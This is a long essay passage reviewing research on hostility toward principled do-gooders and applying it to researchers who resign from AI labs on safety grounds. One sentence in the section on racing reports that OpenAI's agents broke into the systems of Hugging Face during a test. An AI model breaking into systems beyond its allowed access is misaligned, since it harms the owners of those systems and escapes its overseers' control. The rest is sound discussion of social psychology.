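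The studies' statistical power gives a stronger reason to suspect that the published results are somewhat flattering. Replication Index estimates that Studies 2 to 4 typically had 63 percent power. If four experiments each had a 63 percent chance of a significant result, all four would get one only about 16 percent of the time. Estimates of power based on a study's own results are very rough, so this is only another hint.

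Replication Index predicts whether a replication will work by combining its power estimates with a penalty for an improbably high rate of success. A score above 0.5 means a replication is more likely to succeed than fail. Study 4 scores 0.74, Study 3 scores 0.26 and Study 2 scores 0, so Study 4 looks solid by itself, but the other scores make it look less reliable. Replication Index concludes that the original results were unlikely without "some questionable research practices", but its corrected numbers don't justify a statement that strong. It also concludes that the key hypothesis "remains to be demonstrated" and that both the original and the replication have flaws, which seems fair.

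### Shoppers, players and peers

Other researchers have looked for hostility to do-gooders without a burglary line-up, so their results don't depend on whether that task still works. The closest parallel comes from research on early adopters of environmentally sustainable products. *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?* reports a successful replication of an earlier finding that these people can irritate other consumers and discourage them from adopting the products themselves.

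In this research, the innovators gave either moral or self-interested reasons for their choices. Participants whose own behaviour was in question were more likely to feel threatened by the innovators who gave moral reasons, and to put them down. Other participants rated the moral innovators more favourably than the self-interested ones. As with the dinner guest's principle and her allergy, only the reason differs, so the irritation can't come from the choice alone.

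The result matters because it reproduces, with a different moral issue, the reversal between actors and observers that Holubar could not test. It also fits the explanation that people put do-gooders down when their own self-image is at stake. The evidence that the innovators inspired uninvolved people to follow them is weaker, because the trend was not statistically significant. Observers may well approve of someone's principles without following their example.

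Economists and psychologists have found a different kind of hostility in public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Suppose four players each receive 20 coins, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 coins. But a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin he contributes, so he does best by keeping his own money while the others contribute theirs. In some versions, players can then spend coins to fine one another.

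Most fines go to players who contribute little. But *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, reports that some players consistently pay to fine those who cooperate, which researchers call antisocial punishment. It cites experiments by Herrmann and colleagues (2008), among others. The review also describes games in which players vote to evict group members instead of fining them, with similar results.

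Antisocial punishment costs the punisher money, whereas do-gooder derogation is a low opinion of someone, which a player can hold without paying to fine them. A player can also fine a generous person without disliking him or having a guilty conscience. He may want revenge for an earlier fine and guess that a cooperative player was responsible, or he may want to finish with more coins than anyone else.

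The generous player also differs from the moral rebel in the line-up experiment, because he doesn't refuse to take part and needn't give a moral reason for what he does. The others may still feel that his generosity makes them look stingy. To show that this feeling causes the punishment, researchers would have to separate its effect from those of revenge and competition. The games therefore support the claim that good conduct can provoke hostility, but they provide little evidence about why it does.

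The review lists other negative reactions to people who do good. People often refuse offers of help, dislike those who offer it, and may find very generous people unattractive. They also accuse people who do good in public of virtue signalling, or doing it to look good. Some of these reactions have obvious explanations unrelated to morality. For example, someone who turns down help may not want to owe a favour.

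The seven studies in *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (2025) add another reason people dislike do-gooders. Participants considered people who deliberate about which charities do the most good for the money less moral and less desirable as social partners than people who give to whichever cause moves them. People anticipated this reaction, and when the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to donate to causes that evoke more empathy but are less cost-effective.

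These studies make it harder to identify do-gooder derogation from the outside. Someone who dislikes a do-gooder because he seems calculating need not feel accused by him, and people with nothing to feel guilty about could dislike him just as much. To show that threatened self-image is the cause, a study must therefore show that people with something to defend are more hostile than people without it, not just that people sneer at someone principled.

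Research found that adolescents and young adults had relatively favourable attitudes towards a peer who followed his moral convictions under pressure, especially if they scored highly on the tendency to do so themselves. This is compatible with the theory if they judged the peer as observers. The link with their own scores fits Replication Index's prediction that rebels will prefer other rebels. But people generally like those who resemble them, so the link doesn't show that the less rebellious participants felt threatened.

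Another null result concerns a related idea from Monin's earlier work, that people who have shown they are not prejudiced gain a kind of moral credential and then feel freer to say or do things that might look prejudiced. In 2024, researchers completed a preregistered replication of the experiments that Monin and Miller published in 2001, committing to a plan in advance so that they could not choose whichever analysis happened to work. Peer Community In's *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* reports the outcome, and a reviewer there confirmed that the researchers had fully kept to their plan.

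The failed 2024 replication did not involve moral rebels, so it isn't direct evidence against the claim that people resent them. But moral credentials and self-affirmation both depend on the assumption that a small reminder of one's own goodness changes how one deals with a moral question soon afterwards. The failure is therefore a reason to be more cautious about the self-affirmation result, which has the least evidence of any part of the theory.

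### Which parts of the theory have support

The theory contains several claims, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Main weakness | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sometimes think worse of someone for acting well | Studies of vegetarians and sustainable shoppers; punishment of cooperative players | There are several possible causes | Well supported |
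| People who went along with a questionable act like the rebel less than someone who also went along | All four original studies; the replication points the same way | The replication's gap was about half the size and not significant | Weakly supported, but probably true |
| Uninvolved people judge the rebel more kindly than participants do | Studies 1 to 3; sustainable shoppers | The replication had no observers | Weakly supported |
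| People dislike the rebel because they expect him to look down on them | Minson and Monin's experiment on question order | The effect was modest, and most other evidence is correlational | Weakly supported |
| Self-affirmation removes the dislike | Study 4 | The replication did not reproduce it, though it used a much weaker exercise | Not supported so far |

The second judgement depends on how one reads a p-value of .097. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the dislike of rebels probably exists but is smaller than first reported, because the original studies and the replication all found a gap in the same direction, and the replication had too few people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Someone who counts only significant results would say that the effect has failed its one documented test.

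Uninvolved people seem less hostile to the rebel than participants are, but apart from the small Study 1, only the research on shoppers gives much evidence that they prefer him. A safer prediction is that people with nothing to defend will not mind a rebel very much.

A better experiment would use a task that participants agree is wrong, and check that they still think so after doing it. It would include both actors and observers, with about 100 people in each group, and ask what participants think of the rebel's motives as well as whether they like him. It would also separate the rebel's principles from his refusal to cooperate, as one of the follow-up studies did.

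## Why resigning from an AI lab might or might not provoke resentment

Until someone runs such an experiment on AI researchers, we can only reason from the theory to the workplace. The theory predicts that stayers will put down a principled leaver if five things are true:

1. Stayers do the work that the leaver condemns.
2. Stayers care about being moral people.
3. The resignation implies that the stayers should have left too.
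4. Stayers therefore feel judged.
5. They relieve that feeling by lowering their opinion of the leaver.

If one of these isn't true of a researcher who stays, they may still dislike the one who left, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

### Objections to each step

In the line-up experiments, every actor had personally accused Steven Jones. Hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model, and someone who runs the payroll or tries to catch dangerous requests can honestly say that the leaver was talking about other people's jobs. Coxon tried to counter this reply by extending his criticism to safety researchers. He wrote that attempting to solve alignment at speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, according to the Turkish translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. But each employee still bears only a small share of a charge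 against a whole company.

Nearly everyone cares about being moral, but people disagree about what morality requires. A researcher who stays, expects AI to cure diseases and regards talk of extinction as science fiction can take morality seriously and see nothing wrong with his job. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. Monin's SUV owner resents a reproach even though he rejects the principle behind it, but Monin used this example as an illustration and didn't test it.

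The third step looks the weakest. One person's resignation doesn't imply that everyone else should resign, because someone can consistently think that pretraining researchers should leave and safety researchers should stay. Coxon asked his colleagues to demand different conditions, not to quit, and a researcher who stayed but had signed the July petition on pacing AI development could say he had already done so.

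Stayers may also not feel judged, because they have heard the case against their work for years from critics, friends and each other. The line-up participants had thought about their task for only a few minutes and didn't expect the accusation. But few stayers had heard the criticism from a colleague whose post went viral, and it probably stings more when their families have read it too.

The best evidence against the last step is *Evaluating others if they stand up for their moral convictions* (Cramwinckel, Van den Bos and Dijk, 2021). In its first experiment, 207 students at Utrecht University, most of whom supported gay rights, wrote an essay for or against equal rights for gay people. They then read that another participant had refused on moral grounds to write one of the essays. Students who had written against their own convictions had reason to resent someone who had refused to write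 against gay rights. But they rated him as more moral, competent and sociable than someone who had refused to write in favour of gay rights, and they were no harsher on him than students who had written the pro-gay essay.

The person who refused to defend gay rights held an unpopular view in the Netherlands, so he may have made the other refuser look good by comparison. In the second experiment, with 204 participants, the researchers replaced him with someone who couldn't type because of an injury. All the participants wrote the anti-gay essay and again thought well of the moral refuser. They thought less well of themselves only if they had read a moral refusal and believed the experimenter would read their essay.

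The task in the Dutch experiments closely resembles the one in Monin's speech experiment, which had the opposite result. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody in the Dutch experiments rated a person who had gone along with the task, and participants might have liked such a person even better. But the experiments suggest that people can feel bad about themselves without disliking the rebel. Researchers who stay at an AI lab can also relieve that feeling in ways a student in an experiment can't, such as signing a petition, changing teams or resigning.

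### From the laboratory to the workplace

An experiment lasting half an hour differs from a job in several ways that could affect resentment.

| | Line-up experiment | Resignation from an AI company | Likely effect on resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rebel is | A stranger, known from one written answer | A colleague, sometimes a friend | Depends on the friendship |
| Time spent on the work | Minutes | Months or years | Stayers have more to justify, but more practice at justifying it |
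| What is at stake | An answer on a form | Salary, equity, career and friendships | Stayers have more to protect, but better excuses |
| What refusing costs the rebel | Almost nothing | Sometimes a fortune | Lower, because posturing is rarely so expensive |
| Chance to change course | None | Every working day | Could go either way |

The last row may matter most. A participant who has accused Jones can't take it back, so thinking less of the rebel is one of the few responses left to him. A stayer can still resign, which gives him a constructive response but also means he has to keep choosing to stay. The experimenters measured dislike within minutes and never asked whether it lasted, so their results don't show whether a stayer's irritation would fade or grow.

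Bressan argued that a rebel's refusal stings only if he is a peer, and someone who did the same job in the same building is a close peer. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so many of the staff had probably never met him. He had spent most of his three years in pretraining at OpenAI. If familiarity matters, his resignation may have affected his old colleagues there more than the staff at Anthropic.

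Research on real colleagues suggests that familiarity matters a good deal. In *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) asked working adults to recall a time when a coworker had behaved unethically and they themselves had done nothing about it. Each of the 239 people in the analysis was then randomly assigned to recall and rate another colleague who had either taken a stand or also let it pass, and who either had or lacked formal authority. The most common incidents were theft, rudeness and sexual harassment.

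Colleagues without authority seemed less warm if they had objected (an average of 4.10 on a seven-point scale) than if they had let it pass (4.63). Colleagues with authority seemed warmer if they had objected (4.43 against 4.00). Wellman and colleagues think that people expect managers to speak up and juniors to go along, and dislike it when someone steps outside the expected role. This explanation doesn't require guilt. If it applies to AI companies, Leike and Sharma, who led teams, should have had a warmer response than Coxon, whatever they wrote.

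The result for colleagues without authority is fragile because it depends on a statistical adjustment for how well the participant had got on with the colleague beforehand. Without the adjustment, the gap shrinks by more than half and is no longer significant. The adjustment is also debatable, since an objection may affect how people remember the relationship.

Warmth correlated much more strongly with the earlier relationship (0.63) than with whether the colleague had objected (0.06), though the second correlation is low partly because the effects for senior and junior colleagues cancel out. Stayers' feelings about a leaver may depend mostly on whether they liked him before.

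### A convert

The rebel in the line-up experiments refused at once and never accused anybody. Coxon did pretraining for three years before he objected to it, so he is more like a dinner guest who stops eating meat halfway through the meal than one who arrived as a vegetarian.

Having done the job himself could make a resigning researcher's reproach easier to bear. He can't claim to have been better than his colleagues all along, only to have changed his mind sooner. His past also shows that a decent person could do the job. Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen, in *When Do Morally Motivated Innovators Elicit Inspiration Instead of Irritation?*, suggest that a vegetarian who admitted to eating meat once a year would seem less threatening than a strict one, because others would no longer measure themselves against perfection, but they didn't test this. Research on flexitarians, who eat meat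 only occasionally, found that people considered them less moralistic than vegetarians and more socially attractive, but also less committed (PsyPost, 2021).

Conversion could also make the reproach sharper. Stayers can tell an outside critic that he doesn't understand the technology or has never had to choose between his principles and an excellent job. They can't say this to Coxon, because he knew what they know and had similar reasons to stay, which had stopped persuading him. Quitting also calls into question the staff's decision to keep working at the lab, while turning down an offer from Anthropic only calls into question their original decision to join.

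Converts can also be accused of hypocrisy. The experiments in *Moral contamination* tested how a person's ethical history affects people's view of his good deeds. In one story, a man runs into a burning building to save a child's kitten, and participants read that he works with the homeless, that he is a violent criminal, or nothing about his past. An AI researcher's past is nothing like a violent criminal's, so the parallel is loose, but some people may well value Coxon's resignation less because he took part in the race for three years. Outsiders can say so freely, but his former colleagues can't comfortably do so, because they are still doing what they would be blaming him for.

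Most vegetarians in Western countries grew up eating meat, so the students Minson and Monin surveyed were mostly judging converts. Nearly half of the students still wrote down something negative, so conversion clearly doesn't remove the reproach. It probably makes the criticism harder to dismiss and the critic easier to like, but no experiment seems to have measured which effect is larger. The line-up experiment could easily be adapted to test this by having the supposed participant accuse Jones and then ask to withdraw his answer.

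### If we don't build it, someone worse will

People at Anthropic have a standard reason for building something they consider dangerous. They want to build very powerful AI before anyone else because they believe that no rival will act as responsibly and that they therefore have the best chance of working out how to do it safely (Fortune, 2026). Coxon described their reasoning in much the same way, so he and his former colleagues at least agree on what the argument is.

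The argument that it matters who builds AI is an unusually good defence against reproach. Most excuses get weaker when a critic shows that the harm is serious, but this one gets stronger, because the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters who builds it. Researchers who stay can agree with every frightening thing Coxon said and still conclude that they should stay.

On this view, leaving can even look like the selfish choice. The researcher who leaves clears his conscience, and the company replaces him, perhaps with someone who worries less. Coxon conceded part of this argument, acknowledging that his resignation would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A researcher who stays and thinks this way may find Coxon naive, but he has little reason to feel accused.

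Coxon challenged the argument's weakest assumption, that the race will go on whatever anyone does. He was optimistic that companies could coordinate. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and he thought warnings like this had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, which he thought might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. If companies can agree to slow down, winning the race is no longer the obvious way to keep people safe.

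He also told Axios that the industry can be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people can use this paranoia to justify pushing ahead regardless, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He doesn't seem to have raised the related problem that researchers at every company can say their rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right.

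The argument also makes stayers' self-respect depend on how their employer behaves. Someone who stays because Anthropic is more careful than its rivals needs it to remain so. Huamani (2026) reports that the company recently said it was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the ...". Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. A leaver who had seen it do so would threaten stayers far more than he did.

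Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, so its staff can hardly regard leaving an AI company as disloyal in itself. But people who joined a company started by dissenters may particularly dislike hearing that it now behaves like the one its founders left.

A stayer who uses this argument isn't necessarily rationalising, because it may be correct. Either way, it could prevent the discomfort that the theory requires. OpenAI's staff may avoid that discomfort for a different reason, if Coxon is right that many of them don't take the danger to heart.

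### What makes a moral stand irritate or inspire

Researchers have begun to work out why people react so differently to moral refusals. In *The threat of moral refusers for one's self-concept* (Cramwinckel, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013), participants in two experiments tasted a sausage and then learned that someone else had refused to, for either a moral or a non-moral reason. Participants disliked the moral refuser more, and his refusal made them feel worse about themselves. Those who had washed their hands before learning of the refusal didn't react this way. The hand-washing result deserves the same caution as the self-affirmation essay, since in both cases a very small exercise supposedly changed a moral reaction.

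The sausage tasters disliked the moral refuser, but the students who wrote essays against gay rights admired him. The most likely explanation is that the students already agreed with the refuser, while most people who eat sausages don't think eating them is wrong. In a Dutch-language article, Cramwinckel, van den Bos and colleagues (2013) concluded that people who share a refuser's values admire him and think less of themselves.

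Other researchers are less optimistic about how people who share the rebel's values will react. *Communication strategies for moral rebels* (Brouwer, Bolderdijk and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which rebels threaten exactly those observers who share their concern but fail to act on it, and may therefore do more harm than good. Both groups would expect such people to feel uncomfortable about themselves, but they disagree about whether the discomfort turns into admiration or hostility.

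This disagreement matters for Anthropic, where, by Coxon's account, people understand the risks well. If the Dutch essay experiments are the better guide, we should expect the people who stayed there to admire him and feel a little worse about themselves. The sausage experiments seem a better guide to those at OpenAI who think the danger is exaggerated, so we should expect more irritation from them. Resentment might therefore be stronger at OpenAI, which Coxon had already left, than at Anthropic.

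The reason a person gives for a choice also matters. Bolderdijk, Brouwer and Cornelissen told participants about a new type of grocery shop that sells food without packaging. They asked half the participants to sign and share a petition supporting such shops, but made this so troublesome that 84 percent of them declined. Everyone then read a Facebook post by Tim, a fictional student who said he had signed either to protect the environment or to save money.

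The 214 people in the analysis rated Tim on a seven-point scale:

| | Tim signed for the environment | Tim signed to save money |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who had declined to sign | 4.41 | 5.08 |
| Participants who had received no request | 5.65 | 4.98 |

The people who had declined also felt less satisfied with themselves after reading the environmental post (4.92) than after reading the money-saving one (5.55). Tim's reason did not significantly affect the others' satisfaction with themselves.

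The design has the same flaw as Monin's third study, because the researchers excluded 19 people who had agreed to sign, all from the half who received the request. But this can't explain the reversal. If about 16 percent of those who received no request were willing to sign, and the rest felt the same as the people who declined, the willing signers would have had to prefer the environmental Tim by more than seven points, when the largest possible difference on the 1-to-7 scale is six.

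It is less clear why Tim's reason mattered. The researchers suspect that he reminded people of their own shortcomings. They doubt that people feared his disapproval, since he was only a name in a Facebook post, but people can easily imagine disapproval from someone they have never met.

Small choices of words can put people off. In three British studies with 1,409 adults, Leach and co-authors found that both meat-eaters and vegetarians who eat eggs or dairy were less keen to get to know a person who called an animal "someone" instead of "something". Cramwinckel's doctoral thesis, *The social dynamics of morality* (2016), concludes that calling an act moral strongly affects how people judge themselves and others, whatever the act is.

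Moral language may still be worth using. According to the University of Groningen, a meta-analysis by Xu and co-authors found that moral appeals have a small positive effect on behaviour, and found no condition in which the effect was negative. Appeals worked less well when they threatened people's sense of autonomy. A researcher who leaves might therefore irritate colleagues and still persuade some of them.

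### How directly the leavers reproached their colleagues

If the wording of a resignation matters, some of the resignations should have provoked more resentment than others. Sharma reproached his colleagues least. He told them that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and that he wanted work closer to his values and sense of integrity, according to the website PWS. He included himself when he wrote about how hard it is to let "our values" govern "our actions". A sensitive colleague might still have wondered whether "integrity" implied a criticism of the people who stayed.

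Hitzig wrote in her New York Times essay that OpenAI seemed to have "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". She was criticising the company and regretting that her job had changed. An engineer could agree with what she wrote.

Leike was ruder. He posted on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which must have been unpleasant to read for people who had worked hard on those products. But he also told OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the company's culture. People may find criticism easier to accept from someone who thinks they can put things right.

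Coxon was the most direct. Near the end of his thread, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. He then asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, which is probably the excuse many of them use. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private.

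Coxon's request for different conditions was much milder. Researchers who stay can make the same request without resigning, and he put the choice to his readers as a question, which leaves them some autonomy. Brouwer and colleagues recommend that rebels talk in ways that inspire self-efficacy, the belief that one can do something about a problem, and Coxon's optimism about coordination may have had that effect.

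Based on wording alone, Coxon should have annoyed his colleagues more than the others did, so his resignation is the most useful of the four for testing the theory. If the colleagues who stayed mostly resented Sharma and admired Coxon, wording would be a poor explanation for resentment.

### Leaving without saying why

People who expect resentment can avoid it by keeping their reasons to themselves. In *How do you know someone's vegan?*, Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022) tested whether vegetarians and vegans do this.

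Each participant joined what seemed to be a group discussion with three meat-eaters, who were working for the researchers. The moderator passed round a petition asking supermarkets to stock more vegetarian and vegan food, and the three meat-eaters declined to sign before the participant's turn. Of 44 participants, 23 (52 percent) signed. When the moderator mentioned beforehand that she had signed, 38 of 45 (84 percent) did.

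In a pilot study, 22 vegetarians and vegans considered two versions of the petition in private, and 89 percent of their answers were favourable. The researchers concluded that many participants in the group had hidden their views to avoid seeming judgemental. Some participants' remarks support this. One said, "I'm not judging meat-eaters", and another volunteered that they had found veganism too difficult and wore leather boots.

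The evidence has some gaps. People in the pilot study only said what they would do, and the researchers didn't randomly assign participants between the pilot and the group. When the moderator didn't support the petition, she said she hadn't signed it either, so participants faced four refusals instead of three. The results could also reflect ordinary conformity, as the researchers acknowledge, because people often go along with a group even when no moral issue is involved.

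If some AI researchers also hide their moral reasons, a departure that looks like an ordinary career move may be a principled one. A researcher might say that he wants a rest or has a new project, much as a vegetarian might say that she doesn't like the taste of meat. Researchers might also be discreet because of confidentiality agreements, equity or the wish for a good reference. Sutskever's polite farewell could be explained by any of these reasons, or it could have been sincere.

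Quiet departures also distort the evidence about resentment, because we can study only the people who were willing to speak. If people with hostile colleagues are more likely to keep quiet, the public reactions will look kinder than those the quiet leavers would have faced. But outspoken people may also be more abrasive than average, which would make the public reactions look harsher. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't assume the famous resignations are typical.

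The moderator's support made a large difference in the petition study, which suggests that allies could matter for researchers who leave. A researcher who sees a senior colleague publicly agree with someone who has just resigned may feel safer giving his own reasons if he later resigns. If so, principled resignations should cluster, although they could also cluster because several people objected to the same event.

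Researchers who leave on principle may also overestimate the hostility they would face. Meat-eaters greatly exaggerated how harshly vegetarians judged them, and vegetarians who keep quiet may be making a similar mistake about meat-eaters. Cramwinckel and colleagues suggested, based on the essay experiments, that defending a moral cause may have milder social consequences than people fear. If that is true at AI companies, some researchers may have left quietly to avoid resentment that few colleagues would have felt, and those colleagues never heard an objection they might have shared.

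## Telling resentment from ordinary criticism

A researcher who quits on principle will attract hostile replies whether or not anyone feels accused. Before calling a reply do-gooder derogation, we have to consider the ordinary reasons for criticising someone who has just said something controversial in public.

Suppose Ruth trains language models at an AI company, then resigns and writes that nobody should build larger models until someone can check that they are safe. Six people criticise her, each for a different reason, and all of them could do so without feeling guilty.

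### Disagreement and doubts about expertise

Ruth's old teammate Daniel replies that researchers learn to check large models by building them, so stopping would leave everyone as ignorant as before. This is disagreement on the merits, because Daniel could make the same objection to an outside critic, or to a colleague who made Ruth's argument and kept her job.

Someone who offers an argument may still feel threatened, though. Minson and Monin tentatively suggested that people who have just imagined someone morally reproaching them defend their own conduct more strongly if they get no chance to criticise that person. Daniel may have looked for his argument because Ruth's post upset him, but it could still be a good argument, and she would have to answer it.

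A biologist questions Ruth's expertise, pointing out that her post makes claims about engineered viruses and that she has no training in biology. Resentful people can raise the same doubt, and Monin expected them to dismiss well-meaning rebels as naive. One check is whether the biologist holds people who agree with him to the same standard. If he quotes a software engineer who thinks engineered viruses are nothing to worry about, he is biased, although the bias needn't come from resentment.

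### Punishing disloyalty

Tom, a friend of Ruth's at the company, agrees with her about the danger but is furious that she quoted a private meeting. He is punishing disloyalty. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, so Tom can think Ruth is right and still feel betrayed.

Outsiders seem to mind disloyalty much less. Kellogg Insight's *Are Whistleblowers Seen as Heroes or Snitches* (2024) describes six studies by Zachariah Berry, Ike Silver and Alex Shaw. In one, 200 people read workplace stories, including one in which a technology company employee tells a colleague that he has been stealing code. Participants thought a colleague who reported him was more moral and a better leader than one who kept quiet, even when the two were close friends. They recognized that reporting a friend was disloyal, but the disloyalty hadn't harmed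 them.

People can lose goodwill by leaving a group even if they expose nobody. Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues (2014), in *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition*, had people watch a staged online chat in which a team tried to solve a logic puzzle. Towards the end, one member left, either to join a competing team or without joining anyone. The 75 people analysed in the second experiment rated members who stayed an average of 5.47 on a seven-point scale and members who left 3.64. One of the seven questions asked how loyal the person was, so leavers were bound to score lower on it, but that question could account for less than half of the gap.

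Guilt can't explain why the people watching the chat rated the leaver lower, because they had done nothing wrong and he gave no moral reason for going. They were harsher on a member of their own team who joined the rivals than on one who simply left. The comparisons between types of leaver are shaky, because the researchers excluded 25 of the original 100 participants for misreporting whether the leaver had joined the rivals, which left about 19 people for each version.

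The distinction matters for Coxon, who had left OpenAI for a direct competitor before he left Anthropic in protest. Anyone at OpenAI who holds the first move against him has a grievance that predates the protest. In the third experiment, people imagined someone leaving a real group they belonged to just before a decisive contest, and those who disliked the rival group more judged the leaver more harshly. People who believe their company is in a race may be unusually touchy about departures for the same reason.

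Resentment and charges of disloyalty can also occur in the same office. In *Do-gooder derogation and the competition to be moral*, an article in the student magazine Buzzsaw, Monin distinguishes two groups who turn against whistleblowers. Some people lose something directly when the facts come out. Others saw the wrongdoing and said nothing, and he thinks anyone who speaks up implies that these people failed in their duty. He said that whistleblowers "can suffer do-gooder derogation from other bystanders".

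He said this in an interview and cited no experiment for it. But if he is right, people can feel accused without having done the questionable work. Someone in payroll who has privately worried about AI for years but never mentioned it at work may feel that Ruth was talking about him.

### Harsher judgement of one's own dissenters

Helen, a lawyer at the company, thinks Ruth's resignation letter is a disgrace, but she shrugged when a researcher at a rival firm published a nearly identical one in the spring. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect, in which people judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing.

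The effect appears in textbooks, but many of the studies behind it were very small. *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment* (Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues, 2023) tested it in six experiments with 1,132 people in France and the United States. American participants read about a fight between basketball fans at the 2016 Olympics, started by either American or foreign fans. French participants read about a homophobic or dogmatic person who either did or didn't share their age group or nationality. The experiments found no substantial difference in how participants judged insiders and outsiders (d = −0.01, where zero means no difference).

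Their 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.07 to 0.06, looks too narrow because they seem to have treated several answers from one person as answers from different people. Counting each person once gives roughly −0.13 to 0.11, which still allows only a small effect.

These numbers are weaker evidence against Helen's reaction than they appear. Nobody in the stories had criticised the group on principle or left it, and the insiders were strangers who merely shared the participants' nationality or age. Bonetto and colleagues didn't preregister the studies, and they point out that they tested only how people judge deviants, while the full black sheep effect also includes extra warmth towards well-behaved insiders.

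Other researchers do find harsher judgement of insiders. Tang, Shepherd and Kay (2023), in *Morality's role in the Black Sheep Effect*, attribute it to worries about the group's cohesion. That could explain the difference, since a brawl among basketball fans is unlikely to threaten national unity, while a viral resignation might well persuade other employees to leave. In Travaglino's experiments, too, people judged insiders more harshly than outsiders only if they had joined the competition. Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter (2026), in *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19*, were still trying to separate the effects of group identity and group norms. The evidence so far doesn't let us assume that staff will judge people who leave their own lab more harshly than people who leave a rival.

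Groups may also protect their image more quietly, by treating a deviant member as an exception. Khosrowtaj (2024) studied whether people do this for their own group while blaming an outsider's conduct on the outsider's culture. Helen's company could do the same to Ruth by saying her letter reflects her own unhappiness and not the company.

An objector's rank can also affect how colleagues respond. Wellman and colleagues point out that people who hear a colleague object at work have often gone along with the practice themselves, and so should feel some threat to their self-image. Threat alone therefore doesn't explain why they forgive some objectors more readily than others. In a laboratory experiment with virtual teams, a member refused to complete a task because of concerns about child labour. Teammates tended to see objectors without formal authority as colder than those who had it, and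 treated them worse as a result.

### Business, politics and publicity

Martin has invested heavily in AI companies and expects Ruth's proposal to cost him money. He calls her a puppet of people who want to regulate the industry, but his opposition is commercial. A politician who opposes regulation might make the same accusation for partisan reasons. Martin would probably have shared Ruth's post if she had criticised only a company he was betting against.

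Martin also has a tactical reason to attack Ruth instead of her argument, so an attack on her motives can be calculated rather than resentful. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students and 199 other adults scientific claims accompanied by different kinds of criticism. They concluded that attacking the scientist may damage a claim as much as attacking the evidence, and that an alleged conflict of interest may be as damaging as alleged fraud.

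Finally, a reporter notices that Ruth announced a book on the day she resigned, and wonders whether the resignation was part of the marketing. This suspicion that she wanted publicity may be justified. In another study that Kellogg Insight describes, the colleague who reported the wrongdoing already disliked the wrongdoer. Onlookers gave him no more moral credit for reporting it than for staying silent. They had no reason to feel guilty, and they doubted his motives because of that dislike.

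Suspicion can also come from feeling outdone. Arber Tasimi, a psychologist who studies generosity in children, told Buzzsaw that he once put a dollar in a coffee shop's tip jar and then saw the next customer put in two. He remembers thinking, "I don't know this guy but I really hate him", and he began to look for selfish reasons for the bigger tip. Tasimi had no evidence beyond the extra dollar, whereas the reporter can point to a book announcement.

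### Signs of resentment

The theory makes four predictions that could help us recognise resentment. Hostility should be greater among people who did the same work, target the leaver's character, rise with the reproach people expect from the leaver, and fall after self-affirmation.

| Sign | Can we see it in public posts? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People who did the same work are more hostile | Partly, if we know their jobs | Disloyalty; harsher judgement of one's own dissenters |
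| The attack is on character | Yes | Business or political interests; disloyalty; suspicion of publicity |
| Hostility rises with expected reproach | Rarely | People may expect reproach from someone because they dislike them |
| Hostility falls after self-affirmation | No | The exercise may just put people in a good mood |

The first sign is the most useful observable one, provided we distinguish people who do Ruth's kind of work from people who only share her employer. If Tom's kind of anger is common, everybody at her company should be annoyed with her, including the lawyers. If the theory is right, the people who train models should be angrier than the lawyers, and people who train models at other companies should be annoyed too, even though they never worked with her. Commercial rivalry could also explain annoyance at other companies, so the comparison inside her company is cleaner.

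Tasimi's research suggests that comparing other people's generosity with our own affects how we judge them from an early age. Children could give some of their six stickers to a child who had none, and they gave about three. They then heard about one child who wanted to give five and another who wanted to give one. According to Buzzsaw, children still generally preferred the generous child as a friend, but much less strongly when they could compare his giving with their own. Resentment may therefore show up only as weaker praise.

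Character attacks are easy to spot, but most of the other explanations would also account for them. The wording may help a little. Any critic might say "she wants to sell books", while "she thinks she's better than us" suggests that the speaker expects her to judge them, which is the cause of the hostility according to the theory. However, few people write down that they feel judged, and someone who already disliked Ruth might accuse her of acting superior for that reason alone.

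Researchers can't study self-affirmation through posts, because they have to give the exercise to some people and withhold it from others. The replication also failed, so we can't be confident that the exercise works.

Another weakness of public posts is that people choose whether to write them. An employee who can't stand Ruth can say so in a private chat or at the pub, where it won't annoy his employer or her friends. The public record will then contain mostly posts from kind colleagues, whatever the others think. It could also miss admirers who are afraid to praise someone who has just embarrassed the company.

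### How much one motive attack tells us

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability from new evidence, shows how little we can conclude from a single hostile reply. Suppose that resentment drives 20 percent of hostile replies to researchers who leave AI labs, and that 60 percent of the resentful replies and 30 percent of the others contain a motive attack. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them.

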